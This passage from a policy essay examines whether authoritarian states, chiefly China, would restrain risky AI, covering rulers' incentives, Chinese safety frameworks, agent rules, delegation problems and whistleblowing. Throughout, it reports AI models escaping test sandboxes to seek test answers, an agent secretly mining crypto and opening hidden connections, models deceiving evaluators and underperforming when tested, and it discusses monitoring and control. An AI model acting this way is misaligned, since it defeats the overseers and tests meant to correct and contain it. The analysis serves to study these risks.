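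Selectorate theory raises a similar worry. Supporters stay loyal because a defector would probably lose his privileges, but a threat like that could work on a model only if training had given it a preference for keeping something it could lose. If training had made it prefer to keep running, threatening to switch it off might work, but might also teach it to hide whatever would get it switched off.

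Veitch underestimates the other means of control that states have. A government can jail engineers, seize chips and cut off electricity. Developers can also retrain a model, which no ruler can do to a general. If retraining worked perfectly, a dictator would have less to fear from AI than from his own officers, who can always change their minds. How much he fears AI will therefore depend on how reliable he thinks alignment methods are, and if he overestimates them, he will fear it too little.

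### Why an insecure ruler might gamble

In April 1982 Argentina's military rulers, who faced a recession and large protests, invaded the Falkland Islands. A victory might have kept them in power, but they lost the war in June, and civilian rule returned the following year. Political scientists call this kind of risk "gambling for resurrection". Hein Goemans, who studied how the First World War ended, argued that leaders who expect prison, exile or death after even a small defeat have little reason to accept one.

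The same reasoning can apply to AI. Let r be a ruler's chance of falling to his rivals if he develops AI cautiously. Suppose that fast development would halve that chance, because better AI strengthens his army and police, but would add a chance q of losing control of the AI. If losing control is c times as bad for him as losing office to rivals, he will choose speed when r/2 is greater than cq, or

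q < r/(2c).

The table shows the largest risk of losing control that he would accept. For simplicity, it ignores the small chance that both disasters happen.

| Ruler's chance of falling if he is cautious (r) | Risk he accepts if both disasters are equally bad for him (c = 1) | Risk he accepts if losing control is twice as bad (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 10% |

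The least secure ruler accepts 20 times as much risk as the most secure one, although all three want to survive equally. An elected leader who expects to lose can be tempted to take the same kind of risk, but he has less reason to because he can usually leave office safely. The numbers depend on the assumption that fast development helps against rivals. If an advanced model would mainly enrich the ruler's opponents, fear of rivals and fear of AI would both make him slow down.

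Rivals abroad could matter more than rivals at home. thezvi points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that a country about to face another country's superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, cannot know what is coming but knows that waiting may be fatal. It might then consider preventive action, including war, or less drastically, race to build its own. Caution at home also seems less worthwhile to a government that thinks a foreign developer may well lose control of its AI anyway. If the government puts that chance at 50%, and the foreign AI would do as much damage as its own, removing its own risk reduces the overall chance of disaster by only half as much as it would if there were no foreign risk.

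Xi's position at home looks secure, which should make him cautious, but his government sees itself in a technological contest with the United States. China's record is therefore a useful test of whether the fear of losing control is stronger than the fear of falling behind. Speeches are the weakest evidence, because a government can make them without giving anything up. Enforced rules are stronger evidence, and the strongest would be China giving up a real advantage for safety.

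### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen, China's minister of state security, published an essay in the magazine of the CAC, the country's internet regulator. He listed six risks from AI development, which the financial site JRJ set out in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

| Risk, in Chen's order | What he describes | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Fake video, generated text and automated accounts spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
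| Cyberattacks | New models make it faster to find software flaws and write malicious programs | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign agencies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive material into foreign products | Spies and careless users |
| Unequal development | Blacklists, technology controls and closed systems hold other countries back | Countries that lead in AI |
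| Social governance | Opaque algorithms and poisoned data worsen bias, and automated decisions make it unclear who is responsible | Flawed systems, misuse of data and outdated laws |
| Warfare | AI helps armies to find and strike targets, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Armed forces |

None of the six involves an AI pursuing a goal of its own. Chen comes closest when he discusses open-source agent tools, including one nicknamed "Lobster" that became very popular in China in early 2026. But he worries that outsiders could use the tool to take remote control of a user's device, or that it could leak private information. He describes cybersecurity as entering a phase of "AI versus AI", with people or governments behind both sides.

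Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber but did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). His proposals include stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that gives early warnings, more research on chips and software, and faster legislation (China Daily, 2026, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*). The platform might well catch a runaway AI agent, but in his essay it is meant mainly to deal with human enemies.

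Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the party worries most about what AI could do to its political control. The order of the list supports that reading, but Chen's job also explains much of that order. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police, and a spy chief in any country would probably write about spies and subversion. He almost certainly knew about the other danger, because the agency that published his essay had been describing it for two years.

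### From the safety frameworks to an "intelligence explosion"

The CAC oversaw the first version of China's AI safety governance framework in September 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that this version did not rule out that a future AI could obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The second version, in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence before the AI began seeking power, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

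In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should be a trusted tool and must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and for timely improvements to measures against loss of control. He compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, can refer to anything that gets out of hand, including a rumour or a badly supervised market. The speech is therefore compatible with the framework's scenario of an AI that seeks power, but does not commit Xi to it.

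Party commentators interpreted the meaning differently. An editorial on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, said that stability without speed amounts to stagnation, while speed without stability is reckless. The dangers it named were biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data. Gu (2026), in *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, a commentary in the party newspaper People's Daily, argued that AI has no consciousness, so whether it does good or harm depends on who uses it and for what. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, published in another party journal, described AI as a tool for developing production and warned that both panic about machines replacing people and blind faith in algorithms could lead to strategic misjudgement.

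A week after Xi's speech, *Qiushi*'s website also published a commentary that took the opposite view of the technology, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026). It discussed an incident that OpenAI had just disclosed. During a test of hacking skills, two of OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the test's answers. Zhong explained that the models needed no malice to do this, because a capable system that keeps pursuing one goal with enough tools can combine thousands of small steps into something its designers never imagined, even if every sentence it writes is harmless.

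Zhong's explanation exposes a mistake in Gu's argument. A guided missile has no consciousness either, but it will still follow the wrong target if its guidance fails. Gu seems to partly accept this, since he also warns that a fine horse without reins could become a wild one. An official who believes that only users make AI dangerous will concentrate on finding bad users, while one who accepts Zhong's explanation will also want to test what a model does when everyone involved means well.

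The strongest statement was a November article in *Qiushi* itself about an "intelligence explosion". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned that AI might acquire aims people never intended and endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, a US specialist on Chinese AI policy, believes no outlet of such standing had written about existential risk in stronger terms. But the article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

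Over two years, the idea of an AI that seeks power moved from a regulator's technical document to a journal that party officials read for guidance, so it is hard to dismiss as something said only for foreign audiences. But some of the commentary is useful to the party in other ways. Zhong, for example, used the OpenAI incident to argue that the US gives too little attention to safety because it prefers market-led development. The idea of a power-seeking AI also does not seem to dominate official thinking, since CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

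### Rules for AI agents

The frameworks are guidance, with no specific penalty for companies that ignore them. In May 2026 the CAC and other government departments issued more detailed guidelines on agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software flaws. They also state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

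These requirements are sensible, and they deal with agents' actions rather than their political opinions. But the user's final say may mean little in practice. A user who spends ten seconds approving each step of a 2,000-step task will need more than five and a half hours. Most people will approve the whole task at once, and could then miss a dangerous sequence of harmless-looking steps.

It is also unclear how strictly officials will enforce the guidelines. Gu lists the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI under laws and regulations, but says the agent guidelines give the industry a predictable policy environment. The guidelines' full title mentions "innovative development" as well as proper use. A revised Cybersecurity Law now covers AI too, and a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, said in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

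The binding Interim Measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in China but exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it publicly. This gap matters more for loss of control than for censorship, which is concerned with what citizens might read. A model can cause harm before its release. Two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before the more capable one was available to the public. A Chinese developer could run a similar test without the approval it needs to release a chatbot.

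Under Chinese standards, developers may commission outside safety assessments, and outside researchers are expected to examine open models. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this. Such monitors could examine a model before its release, but they would also see how the company and the state treat political information, which gives the Communist Party a reason to keep them out.

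### What Chinese developers test and publish

Some Chinese researchers took loss of control seriously before their government said much about it. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and other Chinese experts met foreign colleagues in Beijing and set red lines for AI. They agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its creators. In January 2026 People's Daily published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance.

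Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could cross one of those red lines in late 2024. They gave two open-weight models the software needed to act as agents and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 made a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in 90%. Because the models were following instructions, the trials tested their ability to copy themselves rather than any tendency to escape.

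China has people who can test AI models for serious dangers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a wider set of tests covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, self-copying and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory set a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for unacceptable danger. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but that most had crossed the yellow line for manipulation. It could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons.

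Chinese companies publish much less about such dangers. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but a signature does not show what a company tests or what result would make it delay a model. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers in December 2025. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud a D or D-. None of the eight scored higher than a D for its plans to keep advanced AI under control.

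The grades are now a year old, and companies score higher for publishing their policies, which is more customary in the United States. A Chinese company might share its results only with regulators. That could make its own models safer, but other developers would learn nothing from its mistakes, and foreign governments could not tell whether the company was careful.

Recent events suggest the problem is no longer hypothetical for Chinese models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. US models had done similar things, so this doesn't show that Chinese models are especially prone to evading restrictions. But Moonshot cannot correct the copies of K3 that other people run.

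Chinese developers also want AI to take over more of their own research. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI to match human abilities but do not yet expect it to far exceed them. If so, their executives may see self-training as a way to save labour and miss its connection to the explosion that *Qiushi* described.

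### Why Beijing refused to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several US AI companies called for slower development at the frontier. According to Puel, they included Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, while Chinese executives and leaders stayed quiet about the pace of progress. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that Beijing dismissed the US calls. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic.

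Chinese officials and commentators give several reasons for continuing to develop AI. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants to treat innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement. Xi said in Shanghai that no country should put its own security above that of others, and China Daily quotes Chen as opposing "hegemonism and technological barriers". Zhong argues that the right response to the risk is faster governance, and that refusing to develop AI is not an option. Yang points to China's weaknesses, including its dependence on foreign chips and its habit of following paths that others have opened. He hopes China can overcome them with its abundant electricity, complete range of industries and many opportunities to apply AI.

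None of these reasons depends on thinking that AI is safe. If the leading country proposes that everyone should stop, the country behind it will naturally suspect an attempt to preserve the lead. If China is eight months behind and both countries pause for six, the gap will still be eight months, and China will have lost six months in which its power stations and factories might have helped it catch up. Chinese leaders could fear losing control of AI and still reject such an offer, especially when they could not check whether US companies were keeping to it. President Trump also dismissed the warnings, to protect the US lead, so the refusal is weak evidence about authoritarian rule in particular.

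Beijing's actions when it had a free choice are more informative. It could have required independent tests of Kimi K3 for dangerous behaviour before Moonshot published the model's parameters, without any other country's permission. Instead, Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, celebrated the release as part of China's contribution to AI governance and noted that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model in the world. Officials may have judged correctly that K3 was too weak to cause a catastrophe, but they gave up the chance to recall it if they were wrong.

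The party has accepted large losses for the sake of caution in other cases. It stopped Ant's record stock market listing, and its political rules make chatbots more expensive to build and less useful. There is no public record of it making a comparable sacrifice to reduce the risk that AI will escape human control. China's developers are still months behind the US frontier, so the party may not yet have had to choose between keeping a dangerous model and giving up a lead. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model could force such a choice. If regulators held that model back until outside experts had tested whether people could still correct and stop it, they would be sacrificing progress to keep AI under human control. So far, regulators have mainly asked developers to improve their safeguards while continuing to build.

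## Why a ruler's order to build safe AI may not be carried out

Suppose Xi Jinping decided that no Chinese company may train a model that people cannot correct or stop. He would rely on others to carry out the order and inspect the models. A ministry would turn his decision into rules, local officials would supervise the companies, managers would set deadlines, and engineers would design the training. Each of them knows more about the work than the person who ordered it, and each has other concerns. Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting such a delegate to do what you want.

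### From the ruler to the model

| Delegate | What it wants | What it can hide | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | A larger role than rival ministries, and no scandals | Failures in its own area | Party inspectors, rival ministries |
| Local government | Growth, tax revenue and promotion for its leaders | Weak enforcement, false statistics | Inspectors from Beijing, complaints from residents |
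| Developer | Customers, investors and permission to operate | Test results, failed training runs | Registration with the internet regulator, outside testers |
| Engineers | Good pay, interesting work and a launch on time | Odd results that they did not follow up | Managers, colleagues, computer records |
| Model | Nothing in the human sense, but training favours whatever scores well | Abilities or behaviour that do not appear in tests | Tests, monitoring, retraining |

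The ruler also relies on subordinates to report dangers. Suppose engineers must notice a danger and tell their managers, who tell the local regulator, who tells the ministry, which tells the ruler. If each of these five steps works 80% of the time, the ruler hears about only 33% of the dangers. If engineers could report directly to the ministry, there would be three steps and the ruler would hear about 51%.

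The order itself may also be ambiguous. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued the latest version of the country's safety framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in 2026. The framework calls innovation the first priority but also makes preventing risk its starting point and goal. Regulators are supposed to leave room for mistakes while holding a firm line on safety. An official who can't do both will probably favor growth, because his superiors measure it every quarter.

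The framework warns that the model itself may break rules to complete a task, obtain access or resources without permission, deceive its evaluators and hide what it can do. It also mentions models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Engineers can therefore pass on wrong results in good faith.

### Why weak rulers choose less able subordinates

A ruler could reduce these problems by appointing people who understand the technology, but able subordinates are also more dangerous to him. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, and the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled it in the paper *Dictators and Their Viziers*. One of them summarised the argument in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013): competent subordinates recognise the leader's weaknesses and switch sides sooner, so a leader with a weak hold on power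 prefers loyal ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister learns of a plot and can either report it or help the plotters. With his help, the plot has a one in five chance of succeeding. A successful betrayal is worth 2 to him, a failed one is worth −1, and staying loyal is worth 0.

Suppose one plot in five against a ruler succeeds, and a minister gains 2 from joining a plot that succeeds and loses 1 from joining one that fails. If he cannot tell which plots will succeed, he expects 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 from betrayal, so he stays loyal and reports every plot. If he can tell, he joins only the plots that will succeed. He then gains 0.4 per plot on average, and one plot in five brings down the ruler. Harsher punishment would not deter him, because he never joins a plot that fails.

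Most ministers are somewhere in between. Suppose one recognises every plot that would succeed, but also thinks half of the hopeless ones are promising. Out of 100 plots, 20 would succeed, and 40 of the 80 hopeless ones would also look promising to him. A plot that looks promising therefore has a one-in-three chance of success, and his expected gain from joining it is zero. If his judgement were any better, he would betray the ruler.

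An able minister also makes the country run better, so the ruler has to weigh that benefit against the danger. Let p be the chance that a plot would succeed with the minister's help, Y the value of staying in office, D the harm the ruler suffers if he falls, and B the extra benefit from an able minister. Facing one plot, he prefers the able minister when (1 − p)(Y + B) − pD is greater than Y, or

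B > p(Y + D)/(1 − p).

If staying in office is worth 10, the able minister must add at least this much:

| Chance that a plot would succeed | Ruler can retire safely (D = 0) | Ruler faces prison or death (D = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 10 |

A secure ruler who can retire safely will hire almost any able minister, but a weak ruler who expects to die in prison will do so only if the minister doubles the value of holding office.

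*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) extended the theory to show how a ruler's position can get worse over time. Repressing opponents makes a challenge less likely, but it gives a successor more reason to imprison or kill the ruler, who might otherwise return to power and do the same to the successor. With more to lose, the ruler chooses less able advisers. They are less likely to betray him because they can't tell when he is vulnerable, but for the same reason they give him bad advice. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge exceptions, such as the Spanish dictator Franco, who appointed capable economic reformers late in his rule.

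Subordinates also think about their next job. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) models a subordinate who may get another post after the ruler falls. An able subordinate has less to fear from a change of ruler, so he makes less effort to prevent one. Rulers who value economic performance hire abler subordinates and therefore tend to lose power sooner. Rulers who care more about the distant future hire incompetent subordinates more often, which is another reason not to assume that a patient regime will be careful.

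AI engineers can find other jobs unusually easily, since companies around the world want to hire them. A government could make them more dependent on their current employers by restricting foreign travel, and US news organisations reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees faced such limits. These restrictions might prevent leaks, but they would also make it riskier for engineers to fall out with their employers over safety.

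Not every ruler chooses the least able people. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a newer model in which the danger comes from the ruler's deputy. Most rulers in this model choose deputies of middling ability, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov. Very able rulers can risk appointing very able deputies, and incompetent rulers may have no regular deputy at all. AI could appeal to a ruler partly because it seems to offer a deputy's ability without the ambition that makes a deputy dangerous.

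For AI safety, the trade-off between loyalty and competence matters most among senior officials. An official who understands how to test the system that runs the state's police records probably also understands how a rival could use it. A nervous ruler might instead give the job to a trusted colleague who cannot tell a good safety report from a bad one.

### Whether China promotes competent officials

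China promotes officials for more than obedience, but studies differ on whether economic growth helps their careers. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that between 1979 and 1995, provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found no evidence that growth improved an official's rank in the party's Central Committee, where ties to senior leaders, education and tax collection mattered more.

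Researchers may disagree partly because they studied different levels of government. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan found that economic performance mattered more for promotion in counties than in provinces. This fits the trade-off, since an able county chief can do little harm to the national leader.

Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim found that good performance helped provincial leaders win promotion mainly when they also had connections to someone at the top. They suggest that a shared past makes an able official safer to promote. Daniel Mattingly, who studied military appointments, found that Chinese leaders have favoured loyalty when they felt threatened at home and competence when the threat came from abroad.

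If the same is true of AI, rivalry with the United States should push Beijing to appoint people who understand the technology, but they would not necessarily be good at restraining it. A county chief who wins promotion by attracting data centres may be highly competent and have no interest in slowing one down.

### Hiding bad news

Suppose an accident has already happened in an official's district. If he reports it, he will lose his post. If he hides it, there is a 30% chance that Beijing will find out and punish him twice as severely. His expected punishment for hiding the accident is only 60% of the punishment for reporting it, so he hides it. Making both punishments ten times harsher would not change his choice. He would report the accident only if the chance of discovery were above 50%, or if Beijing punished prompt reports much less than cover-ups.

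Chinese economic statistics show how large the resulting errors can be. In January 2018 Inner Mongolia's government admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. The Binhai district of Tianjin cut its reported output for the same year by about a third. Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song compared official figures with tax records and other data that are harder to falsify, and estimated in 2019 that China had overstated its growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2016.

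According to this study, the central statistics bureau knew that local figures were inflated and adjusted them downwards, but not by enough. Other economists disagree, including one group that used satellite images of night-time lights and concluded that official figures might even understate growth. The provinces' own admissions are therefore better evidence of false reporting than any national estimate.

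A false report about AI could be harder to correct than one about economic output. Statisticians can compare a province's claimed output with its electricity use or tax payments. But if a company says it tested a model for deception and found none, a ministry has no similar figure to compare with the claim unless it can test the model itself.

### Meeting the target and missing the point

Officials can also report accurate numbers and still defeat the purpose of a policy. In the 2000s the Chinese government began to link officials' promotions to readings from water-quality stations, which detect pollution only from factories upstream. Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang found that polluting factories just upstream of a station released over 57% less of one major pollutant than similar factories just downstream. The gap appeared only after the readings began to affect careers, and came mostly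 from cities whose leaders had good prospects of promotion.

Patent subsidies in China created a similar problem. Local governments paid companies and universities to apply for patents because patent counts were a sign of innovation. Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi estimated that the subsidies raised the number of patents by more than 30%. They also found that payments for successful applications encouraged inventors to claim less, which makes a patent easier to get but less valuable. In 2021 the national patent office told local governments to phase out the subsidies and flagged about 815,000 applications as abnormal, a category that includes copied and fabricated work.

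The "AI Plus" programme's penetration target could have the same effect. A hospital could count towards the target whether it installs a diagnostic model or a chatbot that nobody opens. An official who delays an unsafe system lowers the penetration rate.

Safety tests can create the same incentive. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark, a standard set of tests. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, calls this the most comprehensive overhaul since the benchmark began. Another project covers risks such as data leaks and invented answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). These tests will be useful as long as developers do not know the questions. Once they do, they can train the model to pass, just as local officials cleaned up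 the water that reached the sensor.

### How Beijing gets honest information

The central government knows that its officials hide things, and it has several ways to get information without relying on them. One is to have machines collect the data instead. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues found that when China automated its air-quality monitors, reported levels of one common pollutant immediately rose by 35%, because local officials had been reporting figures that were too low.

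Beijing also sent inspectors to every province in 2016 and 2017 to check how well local governments enforced environmental law, and more than 18,000 officials faced discipline as a result. Outside inspectors have less reason to protect local companies, but officials can prepare for a visit by closing factories for a few weeks.

Citizens provide information through petitions and online complaints. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 county governments, and about a third replied. Counties were more likely to reply when the writer threatened to complain to higher officials or organise a protest. In another experiment, researchers reported factories that had broken pollution limits. Public complaints on social media cut later violations by about 60%, much more than private complaints did.

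People who pass on complaints may still leave some out. Pan and Kaiping Chen obtained internal reports from an office that monitored online grievances for its superiors. The office systematically left out accusations of corruption against officials with ties to local leaders.

Press criticism has similar limits. The party has often let journalists expose local wrongdoing but protected national leaders, because the reports help it control officials. Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Sonin found that dictatorships with less oil tend to have freer media. They argued that rulers who cannot live on oil revenue need capable officials, and so need to know how those officials perform. China's leaders need this information too, but under Xi they have given investigative reporters much less freedom than before.

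Most of these methods work best when ordinary people can see the harm, such as black smoke or a river full of dead fish. The public can't see that an AI model behaves differently when it is being tested, so Beijing depends on experts and insiders to detect it.

Some experts do reach China's leaders. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI a few months earlier, warned publicly that AI that can improve itself could escape control. A specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that different groups in China had raised AI safety and gained some attention from the leadership, which had not yet made up its mind. China's leaders have evidently heard the general argument, but it is much harder for them to learn that a particular company's model failed a particular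 test.

### What private developers want

A private developer needs Beijing's approval, but it also has to attract customers, pay for computing power and keep its best researchers. Its founder may also have his own ambitions. These goals can lead the developer to ignore an order, change it or go further than it requires.

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, ran into repeated technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, while still using Huawei's to run the model. The state's encouragement could not remove the chips' technical limits, which the company's engineers understood better than officials did.

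Companies can also influence the rules before they take effect. In April 2026 the CAC, the internet regulator, and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. The draft had required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final version replaced this with a less strict requirement and made several other provisions easier for companies to meet. The changes may have corrected an impractical draft, since few companies could have enough trained staff available at every hour, but they still show that the regulator does not simply impose rules on companies.

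DeepSeek has recently adopted safety rules that appear to go beyond what the law requires. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the policy, published on 3 December, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Before it publishes any model, DeepSeek will test it without the safeguards used on its own website, since those safeguards are not included with the published parameters.

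The policy then compares the model's abilities in each area with those of existing models:

- L1 models are less capable than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them once they pass the relevant safety assessment.
- L2 models match or exceed the best open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. They need further analysis, stricter safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
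- L3 models match or exceed the frontier. They also need the committee's approval, and DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

This system has a sensible basis, because publishing a model adds less danger if a more capable one is already freely available. But a rival's release can lower the requirements for a DeepSeek model even if that model hasn't changed. If several companies use the same approach, each release can make the next one easier to approve.

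The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. So people who want to launch the model serve with people who might want to stop it. Liu adds that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that MiniMax removed some abilities from the public version of its M4 model and will offer them to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions. This keeps dangerous hacking abilities away from criminals. It may also give organisations close to the state abilities that the public cannot have, so the same decision could serve safety, profit and the government.

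### Who would report a dangerous training result

A team linked to Alibaba had to deal with such a result in 2025. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team trained ROME, an agent for long computer tasks, in environments designed to isolate it. During training, the company's firewall raised alarms. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the team first assumed the cause was an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured firewall or an outside attack.

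The alarms kept returning without a clear pattern. The researchers then checked the alarm times against the training records and found that they matched periods when ROME was using tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer. In another it had diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), nobody had instructed it to do this.

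The team published what it found, which is good evidence that Chinese researchers can report embarrassing behaviour. But the conditions were favourable. The firewall gave them a record independent of the agent, the behaviour was not politically sensitive, and they could present it as a research finding. Reporting would be harder if a model damaged a government network, or if its failure delayed a launch that a minister had announced.

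According to Ma, MiniMax also disclosed that during testing and training M4 showed it could combine software flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, and that the company then strengthened its defences. MiniMax had a commercial reason to disclose this, since the same announcement advertised M4's capabilities.

Leading Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety test results for their models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a count by the research company SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine of these developers between 2021 and September 2026. The developers published safety results specific to the model for only 31 of them, and had done so by launch for only nine. They made no safety disclosure at all for 813. Many of the 857 were probably older or minor versions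 that posed little danger, and companies may have tested some of them privately.

Since 1 November 2025, Chinese law has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents to the state within four hours (Morgan Lewis, *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework*, 2025). A leak of personal information about more than a million people is one example. But an incident counts only if it harms a network, a system or its data and adversely affects the state, society or the economy, according to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. A model's failed attempt to deceive its testers would probably not qualify. ROME's mining might not have qualified either, since it seems to have harmed mainly the company itself.

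Other rules leave similar gaps. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), developers must describe their risk management, human oversight and safety assessments when they register a public service, but not when they use a model only internally. AI Safety in China reported that the revised Cybersecurity Law's AI clause creates no new legal requirements, and that an official standard on AI emergencies only briefly mentions the most serious dangers. The government is preparing standards that would cover development as well as deployment, but AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gives no date for them.

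Liability rules could discourage companies from putting safety warnings in writing. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault, and that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer must take. This should encourage testing, but an engineer's written warning could later be evidence that the company knew about a danger, so a cautious manager might prefer to discuss it by telephone.

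An engineer who thinks the company is ignoring a danger could go to his manager, to an ethics committee if the company has one, or to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). But the manager may have promised a launch date, and the local office may belong to a city that has invested in the company. If he goes to a journalist, he risks losing his job and perhaps a charge of leaking state secrets, which Chinese law defines broadly. Chinese engineers will also remember Li Wenliang, the doctor whom Wuhan police reprimanded in January 2020 for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid.

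EA Crux Project's *AI Whistleblower Protections* lists no protection in China specifically for people who report AI dangers, and rates the country's general whistleblower protection as minimal. China does pay people up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for reporting certain offences, such as selling unsafe food. But these schemes cover violations of the law, and training a model that resists correction may not be illegal.

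Protection in the United States is also patchy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 to stop employers from punishing AI staff who report certain dangers or violations. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* points out that the bill would cover a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even when nobody had broken the law. A similar Chinese rule could let engineers report in confidence to an office in Beijing that does not depend on the growth of any company or city. This would give the party better information about its AI without a free press, but only if engineers believed the office would protect them when they reported problems with a project the leadership wanted.

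## What state-led technology projects under authoritarian rule have shown

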